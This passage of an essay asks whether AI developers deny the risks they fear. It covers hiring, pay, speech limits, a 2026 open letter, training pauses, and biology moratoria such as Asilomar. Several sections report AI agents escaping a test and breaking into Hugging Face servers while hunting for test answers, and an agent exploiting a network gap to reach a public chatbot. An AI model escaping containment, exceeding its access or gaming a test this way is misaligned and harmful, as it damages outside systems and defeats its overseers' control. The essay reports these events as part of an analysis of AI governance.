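Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, watched how employees used this kind of procedure. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours sitting in on meetings and working sessions at one technology organization, where a responsible AI team had written templates, workflows and training materials. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the parts on fairness and validation and completed only what helped with her immediate task. One project team filled in its risk assessment afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

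Nahar and colleagues then tested a remedy. They used AI to write short stories about surprising and severe harms that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one story, maintenance software learns to neglect the elevator that a disabled employee depends on, because few people use it. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more generic ones. This suggests that people ignore a procedure partly because its warnings seem unrelated to their work. The experiment did not show whether the practitioners later built anything differently.

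Deng and colleagues found that since 2023 some companies have made fairness testing a routine part of development, where it used to depend on a few motivated individuals. But practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. These findings concern fairness and documentation, and tests for dangerous abilities may be harder to treat as paperwork because someone has to run them and the model can fail. So it is only an inference that safety frameworks make staff at frontier labs less worried than they should be.

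### An interview question about losing everything

Anthropic tries to hire people who would accept a financial loss for the sake of safety. Axios reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company. One applicant recalled the interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety measures that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers choose from suggested questions and have no fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced.

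Two former employees said the question about the stock was not always part of the process, but people posting on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, mentioned it in 2025. The question seems to reflect a worry among the company's leadership, since a source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

The question may do good, because employees who have already imagined the company giving up might find it easier to support or propose that decision. They also learn from it, before they join, that the company considers this possible.

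But the question could also make it easier to continue. A new employee who says yes has promised a sacrifice if someone else decides it is time, and can feel committed to safety without doing anything yet. Employees who know their colleagues all gave a similar answer may also trust the company to stop when it should, and so watch less closely for signs that it should stop now. And the interview reaches only people who have applied, so it misses those who think Anthropic should not be building such systems at all.

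Nobody appears to have tested whether the question predicts what people do. Candidates can guess the right answer, and according to Bloomberg some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews before applying to AI companies. One writer on Blind told an interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If candor gets people rejected, the question selects for tact. However, Anthropic hired at least one person who was willing to lose money over the danger. Coxon left within months, before his shares vested, and he must have passed a culture interview if every candidate has one.

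### Shares, vesting and donations

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees receive them in stages if they stay. Vesting rewards people for finishing long projects, but it also gives worried employees a reason to put off deciding whether to leave, without having to conclude that the work is right. Someone who has doubts in March can sensibly wait for the shares due in June, and by then the next batch may be only a few months away.

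Many Anthropic employees plan to give much of this money away, and Amodei has pledged to donate 80% of his wealth. The company encourages giving by matching donations. According to an employee who commented on Joe Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic, it matches donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares, and donations from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter.

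Employees who pledge shares to charity still have a conflict of interest, though a less selfish one. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $10 million and pledges half of them. With the match, charities would receive $20 million. If the company dropped out of the AI race and its shares lost half their value, the employee's remaining shares would be worth $2.5 million less, but charities would lose $10 million (assuming the company gives its match in shares). An employee who thinks those charities save lives would have a moral reason to protect the share price, which could be harder to set aside than a wish for more money.

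#### Should safety staff own shares?

Carlsmith's decision to take a job at a company he considers dangerous led commenters on his essay to argue about employees' financial stakes in AI companies. One reader thought that anyone who helps judge whether an AI is safe should first make sure that an unfavorable judgment would not cost them a fortune. The reader saw buying shares in other AI companies as less of a problem, because a lab's staff have much more influence over the value of their own employer.

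An Anthropic employee who owned shares disagreed. He said he had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about his shares while doing so. He thought other pressures biased him far more, such as his friendships, his secure and prestigious job, and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Another reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him.

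The critics have the stronger argument. If friendship and status bias people more than money does, that is a reason to guard against all three, and money is the easiest to address because a company can change how it pays people. One commenter made a good counterargument, that an employee who owns shares and still calls for an expensive precaution may persuade colleagues more easily because they can see that he would lose money too.

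Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but that he would accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He wanted to be able to donate, but also to have freedom and security, help his family and perhaps have children. He promised to keep reconsidering. He also pointed out that paying safety staff less than others would push talented people toward capabilities research. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares, though they would still depend on it for their salaries.

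Carlsmith and the employee he agreed with on this point both discussed the conflict in public, which suggests they weren't avoiding the thought of it. But openness doesn't make a person's judgment accurate. Nobody appears to have measured whether owning shares changes the safety decisions of staff at frontier labs. The documented effect of financial incentives is on companies. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders resisted employees' responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

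### Who may say what

#### Approval before publication

Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. The published version still says that the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction, so this kind of review does not always soften what employees write. Companies have good reasons to check, since a careless article could reveal a security weakness or explain how to misuse a model.

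Some former OpenAI employees describe a more restrictive process. Former safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left later that year, also gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving. If they are right, a researcher who knows about a risk could let staff whose job is to protect the company's reputation decide whether the public hears of it.

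#### The agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements could also forbid signers to mention that the agreements existed, so outsiders could not tell why former employees were quiet. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce them. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and dropped them after the criticism of OpenAI.

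Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded in June with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, they asked companies not to punish criticism about risks and to let employees report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization.

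OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline is much better than a ban on criticism. But the concern still goes to the company, and an employee who uses the hotline may feel that the problem now belongs to whoever received the report. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed passed their worries along in much the same way.

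#### The dismissals of October 2026

The latest dispute began when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

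ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

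Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they kept to the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press. They describe the earlier OpenAI as a place where staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. They argue that if the company can suddenly fire people for conduct that was normal a month before, everyone who remains must guess what is allowed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (CBS News, 2026) covers the company's response to the charge that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns.

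Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a clear written policy that people routinely ignore, and then enforce it without warning. Companies also need a policy of this kind, because a researcher who works with outsiders could expose customers' data or details that would help an attacker.

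Even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff if they don't know the reason for it. So far, the main evidence that this happened at OpenAI is the word of the three researchers, who have an obvious interest in the matter but knew their colleagues well. Their account of OpenAI before October is much warmer than Kokotajlo's account of 2024. The culture may have improved in between or differed from team to team.

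Someone who keeps quiet for fear of losing a job is not in denial, nor was anyone at Livermore who obeyed the secrecy rules while privately doubting the work. But a recruit who never hears anyone object to a release can't tell whether colleagues are satisfied or scared, and may learn that objecting is not part of the job. Outside researchers have a similar difficulty. Deng and colleagues call access to people who build AI a significant constraint on research, and staff who fear dismissal for talking to the wrong outsider are unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

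## When have AI developers acted on their fears?

People in implicatory denial accept a danger without changing their behavior in response. But since 2024, some AI developers have signed public letters, resigned, paused training and asked governments to help them slow down. These acts are the strongest evidence against the idea that developers are in denial, though how much they show depends on what the developers gave up and whether anyone's work changed.

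### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest protest came on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models broke in while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

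People at the labs were also already worried that AI was beginning to take over AI research. In early June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. A few days later, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

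*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the labs wanted neutral rules that applied to everyone, and a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

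According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared. It had 1,224 a day later. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, although OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

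The signatories wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had talked to "don't want a pause" but would like the option. In a personal comment on the letter's website, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee supported the letter but opposed stopping, and promised to fight a permanent pause.

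#### How many employees signed

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints figures from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of its employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

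These shares are a rough minimum for how many employees supported the request, and a much weaker measure of how many fear a catastrophe. People who did not sign may have disagreed, kept quiet or never seen the letter, and employees could sign without believing that extinction was likely.

The headcounts also include people who do not build AI, such as lawyers and salespeople. If a third of Anthropic's employees do technical work and every signature came from this group, about 29% of technical staff would have signed. The real proportion is unknown, but the result depends heavily on who is counted.

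Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior employees, who signed at a much higher rate than the overall 4%. Their higher rate fits Marks's claim that senior people are more worried, but it could also be because the organizers asked them first. Anthropic's staff were five times as likely to sign as Google's, perhaps because they were more worried or because it is easier to sign a letter after the chief executive has.

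Most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, since their employers had endorsed the letter. Signing also did not require them to change their work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder." He evidently saw that his success could add to the danger, but the letter gave him no reason to stop looking for improvements.

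### The argument over the letter's wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, criticized the letter clause by clause. Mowshowitz, who had endorsed the letter, published a reply to each point.

Soares first objected to the opening sentence, where the signatories wrote that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed." He found this a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz conceded that the opening sentence softened the danger more than any other.

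Soares and Mowshowitz disagreed more about the phrase "address emerging risks." Soares suspected that the public would think of models breaking into other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people support the request without first agreeing on how bad things might get.

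The letter also mentioned security measures and oversight. Soares thought these would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that mentioning them made the problem look manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz replied that they would help somewhat, and that calling them necessary did not mean they would be enough. Soares also disliked the word "pace" and would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but thought "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He considered "pace" a clever choice because it lacked the history of words like "pause" and "shutdown."

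Although Soares criticized the letter, he was glad it existed and called it progress. He and Mowshowitz mostly agree about what it left out. Soares holds it to the standard he would apply to engineers warning about a dangerous structure, while Mowshowitz judges it as a way to bring influential people together. Mowshowitz is probably right that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer of them.

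But the vagueness that attracted signatories makes the letter weaker evidence of what they believe. Someone could sign it whether they expect human extinction or a few bad years for cybersecurity. A person who fears extinction but chooses the milder words might be in interpretive denial or making a deliberate compromise. Gao's comment shows that at least one signatory had not softened the danger in his own mind. Most of the others left no comment, so nobody can tell from the letter which of these explanations applies to them.

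### Earlier letters and resignations

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was a much smaller protest. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They had reason to be careful, because OpenAI had only recently promised not to enforce its exit agreements against former employees who criticized it. The signers asked for the freedom to report dangers and left others to decide what the companies should do about them. Two years later, the chief scientists of two AI companies and the chief executive of a third openly signed a letter about losing control of AI. Fear of speaking had decreased, at least about this subject and among people at that level.

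Another letter, earlier in 2026, concerned military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic had turned down an arrangement with the US Department of War, and that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. The employees who signed accused the government of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in." They wrote that this strategy could work only if they did not know where the others stood. A public list of names is a good way for people to learn how many of their colleagues share their doubts, which the Livermore weapons scientists had never learned.

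The signatories of the military letter took more of a risk than those of "Pacing the Frontier," because they opposed a deal their own employers were considering. But they objected to particular uses of AI, so the labs could have met every demand and still built more powerful systems as fast as before.

Individuals who resigned gave up the most. They lost their salaries and often their unvested shares, and until OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, former employees who criticized it risked their vested shares as well. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized it. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested.

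Leike, Kokotajlo and Brundage had worked on safety or policy, so their departures did little to slow the development of more capable models and may have made OpenAI less careful. Leike continued his safety work at Anthropic, which suggests he objected more to how OpenAI built AI than to building it at all. Coxon's case is more direct evidence against the idea that developers are in denial, because he had been doing capabilities research himself and stopped.

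Resignations can also influence the people who stay. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, writes that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting after several employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread online. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei published his first essay on slowing down days after an employee had quit over safety. But both companies had also experienced alarming security incidents that summer, and Amodei gave those incidents and the increasing speed of AI progress as his reasons. The resignations may have influenced the timing of the two chief executives' statements more than their views.

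### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped some of its own training. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause, and the company gave details on August 18. It had suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its newest models intended for release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that the suspension lasted two weeks. Some of the work had resumed by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources toward safety.

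One reason for the pause was that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls, though it made the promise before it knew how much it would have to give up. Several outside experts told Fortune that the systems behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have reached that level. If they had, OpenAI was doing what it had promised.

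The pause was expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. As 刘 reports, the company had lost $12.3 billion on its operations in the second quarter, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would mainly delay later ones.

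Outsiders could not check how much of this was about safety. Some people online suspected it was marketing, or feared that labs would start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power by September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power might lose less by delaying a training run, since it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

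The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training environment used a gap in the network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept ChatGPT and its services for developers running. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment.

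When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and it expected to have to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on October 1, six days after the company announced it, according to OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

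Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models that summer. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today (北京商报).

Unlike the letters, these decisions changed what people did at work, but they were responses to incidents that had already happened. The pauses show that AI companies, like NASA, will stop after a visible failure, but they are weaker evidence that the companies will stop for a catastrophe their staff only predict.

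### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In his essay of September 12, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from them if they had time. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

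Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. That commitment would expose the company to more scrutiny, but it did not slow any research. Amodei stressed that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress.

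Anthropic did more in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next models by at least six weeks and delayed the general release of new frontier models until it could better prevent their misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at improving later models.

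Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next models. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods he had said could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei would presumably reply that the rest of the time has to come from an agreement or a law, since one company cannot slow the whole industry.

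Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about whether the delay was real. One asked how anyone could rule out "safety-washing," since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and could use its computers for later stages of training during the six weeks without losing any time. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick after such a public announcement. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is harder to explain as a normal gap between projects. Judging Anthropic's overall record, Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

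OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may surpass people and demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

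The same article, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes its call for "evolving limits" and concludes that they amount to no limits at all. This is a little unfair, because a limit that rises over time can still hold a company back if someone else decides when it rises. But the labs could also raise the limit whenever one of them was ready to pass it, much as Anthropic narrowed its security requirements shortly before they were due to apply. OpenAI had given up nothing for the proposal by the time Downes was writing, and the proposal did not commit the company to slowing down alone.

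### Protest or postponement?

It is easy to argue that AI developers are not in denial. In Bygdaby, people who worried about the climate did not write letters to the editor or press their politicians, but more than a thousand AI developers have written a letter to their government, and some have contradicted their employers in public. They named the danger and said what they thought should follow from it. Leo Gao, for example, has told the public that survival depends on slowing down, so it would be odd to say that he denies the implications of his fears.

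An employee who accepts the replacement argument could sign the letter, go back to training models and be acting on the same belief both times. That belief may be wrong, but holding it doesn't mean the employee has avoided the question.

The opposite case starts with the fact that the signatories asked for tools that someone might use later, without naming a date or a level of danger at which they would want to use them. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. This is sensible preparation, but it also lets worried employees feel they have dealt with the problem while leaving the decision for later. Many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos likewise put off the moral debate until after the first test.

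The signatories also left the next step to a government that was unlikely to take it. Condon reports that Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees have more power over their own managers, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they helped get Altman reinstated after the board dismissed him. The reader expected this letter to achieve as little as the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, and Szilard's petition is a discouraging precedent. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed because such letters give officials cover to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

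Both descriptions could be accurate, but of different people. One engineer who signed might now be pressing managers to slow down, while another might have stopped thinking about the problem since signing. The difference would show in the choices they controlled over the following months, such as which projects they worked on and what they said when their team planned the next training run. Nobody appears to have followed up with the signatories to find out.

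More is known about the companies. Anthropic's delay is the hardest act to reconcile with denial, because the company acted without a new incident, a law or a promise from its rivals. The delay also weakens one of the letter's premises. In July the signatories described intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone, but four months later Anthropic slowed down alone, at least slightly. Perhaps it had always had more freedom than its staff thought. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested instead that American labs had become less worried about Chinese competitors, which were finding it harder to copy American models.

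A few executives can delay a training run, however, so we can learn little from their decision about the engineers who would have worked on it. The transfers to safety teams are better evidence about ordinary staff, though accounts of them do not show how many people asked to move. Capabilities researchers who volunteered would be acting on their fears, but those whose managers told them to move may be no more worried than before.

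Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. If the company starts training on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it solved the problems or lost patience. If it waits longer while its rivals keep training, it will have made a larger sacrifice to avoid a danger that has not yet materialized.

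## What led biologists to halt dangerous research?

Biologists have held back their own research at least three times for fear of a disaster that had not happened. In 1974 they postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different species, in 2012 they paused work on a more contagious bird flu, and since 2024 many have urged their colleagues never to build "mirror" bacteria. The comparison would strengthen the case that AI developers are in denial if the biologists' situation was much like theirs, but would weaken it if stopping was far easier for the biologists.

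### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, about Berg's plan to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed Pollack's worries during a tense conversation, then talked them over with friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. Berg gave up little by doing so, because he kept a related experiment that interested him more and helped win him a Nobel Prize. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

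By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and its president turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974. In July the group published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

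The 11 signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. They included Cohen and Boyer, so some of the people best placed to do this work were offering to wait. The request covered only particular experiments and would lapse once someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, so scientists could agree to it without deciding that genetic engineering was wrong. Still, Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no similar attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

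Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already launched a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, so nobody can be sure that scientists working in secret complied.

#### What Asilomar decided

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to resume the paused research. Most thought it should go ahead under strict rules. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now opposed both the pause and any joint declaration, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The immunologist Niels Jerne, whom Berg had asked to help organize the meeting, did not come. He said he had been ill, but a colleague recalled him thinking "the whole damn thing was wrong."

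The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4), and a level of biological containment. At the lowest biological level, researchers used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. The next level required a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest level, researchers also had to confirm that the weakened version was safe by feeding it to animals. NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

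The voluntary halt lasted seven months. It delayed some researchers' work, but they knew they might soon be able to do most of it more safely.

#### What the organizers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the conference by ruling out any discussion of biological warfare, even though he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. A working group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. Baltimore later explained that participants disagreed about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg's compromise was that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available.

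The organizers could have replied that weapons were a matter for governments. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this treaty between states with the meeting, which individual scientists organized. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but still developed the weapons.

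Critics also object that scientists kept the decision to themselves and reduced it to a question of safety. In 1971 students at a summer school in Sicily argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such experiments at all, though Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. Asilomar focused on those hazards, as he preferred. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) traces a similar change in the American public debate over the next two years, from the ethics of altering human beings to regulation and accidental leaks. Science for the People, a group that opposed genetic engineering, sent a document to Asilomar but no representative. One member said a lone left-winger among 150 scientists would have been "a set-up."

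Self-interest played a part too. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions." They were therefore protecting their field as well as the public, though this doesn't make their restraint insincere. The organizers also set norms for what deserved attention, though they did so openly, from the podium. Participants could discuss at length how to contain an experiment, but had much less room to ask what the technology was for.

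### Bird flu

Biologists paused their H5N1 research only after they had done the most alarming experiments. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to find the genetic changes that might let it spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. They found such changes in experiments on ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human flu. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* points out that both projects fitted research agendas that American officials and the World Health Organization already supported, so the scientists had little reason to expect that anyone would want them to stop.

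Ron Fouchier, one of the lead researchers, helped raise the alarm. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he told a conference a "stupid" experiment had produced an airborne strain. He called the result probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. In late 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two teams' papers without details that might help someone misuse the work.

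In January 2012, the papers' lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause for 60 days any research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Unlike Berg, who had said he was unsure whether his work was safe, they defended their experiments as safe and important. They wanted time to find solutions amid what they called an "intense public debate." They had already finished the disputed experiments, so they paused only the follow-up work.

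The board reversed itself in March and backed full publication, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The researchers extended the pause and ended it after a year. In February 2013 the US health department adopted criteria for funding such work. Researchers had to show, for example, that no safer method could answer their question and that the virus they wanted to make could evolve naturally. Epstein considers the second requirement the most important, because a virus that would never arise in nature can threaten people only if a laboratory makes it.

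This resembles the replacement argument, except that the danger comes from nature rather than a careless rival. Flu researchers could say that the virus might evolve whatever they did, and no agreement could prevent that. AI developers who say that someone else will build superintelligence are talking about other people, who might agree to stop.

#### The government takes over

In 2014 federal laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax. None involved enhanced viruses, but they revived the argument. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively weighed the risks and benefits. Another group, which included both lead H5N1 researchers, replied that the work could be safe and was essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to weigh accurately. In October the White House stopped funding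 experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It said the pause would last until there was a new policy, which the health department adopted in December 2017.

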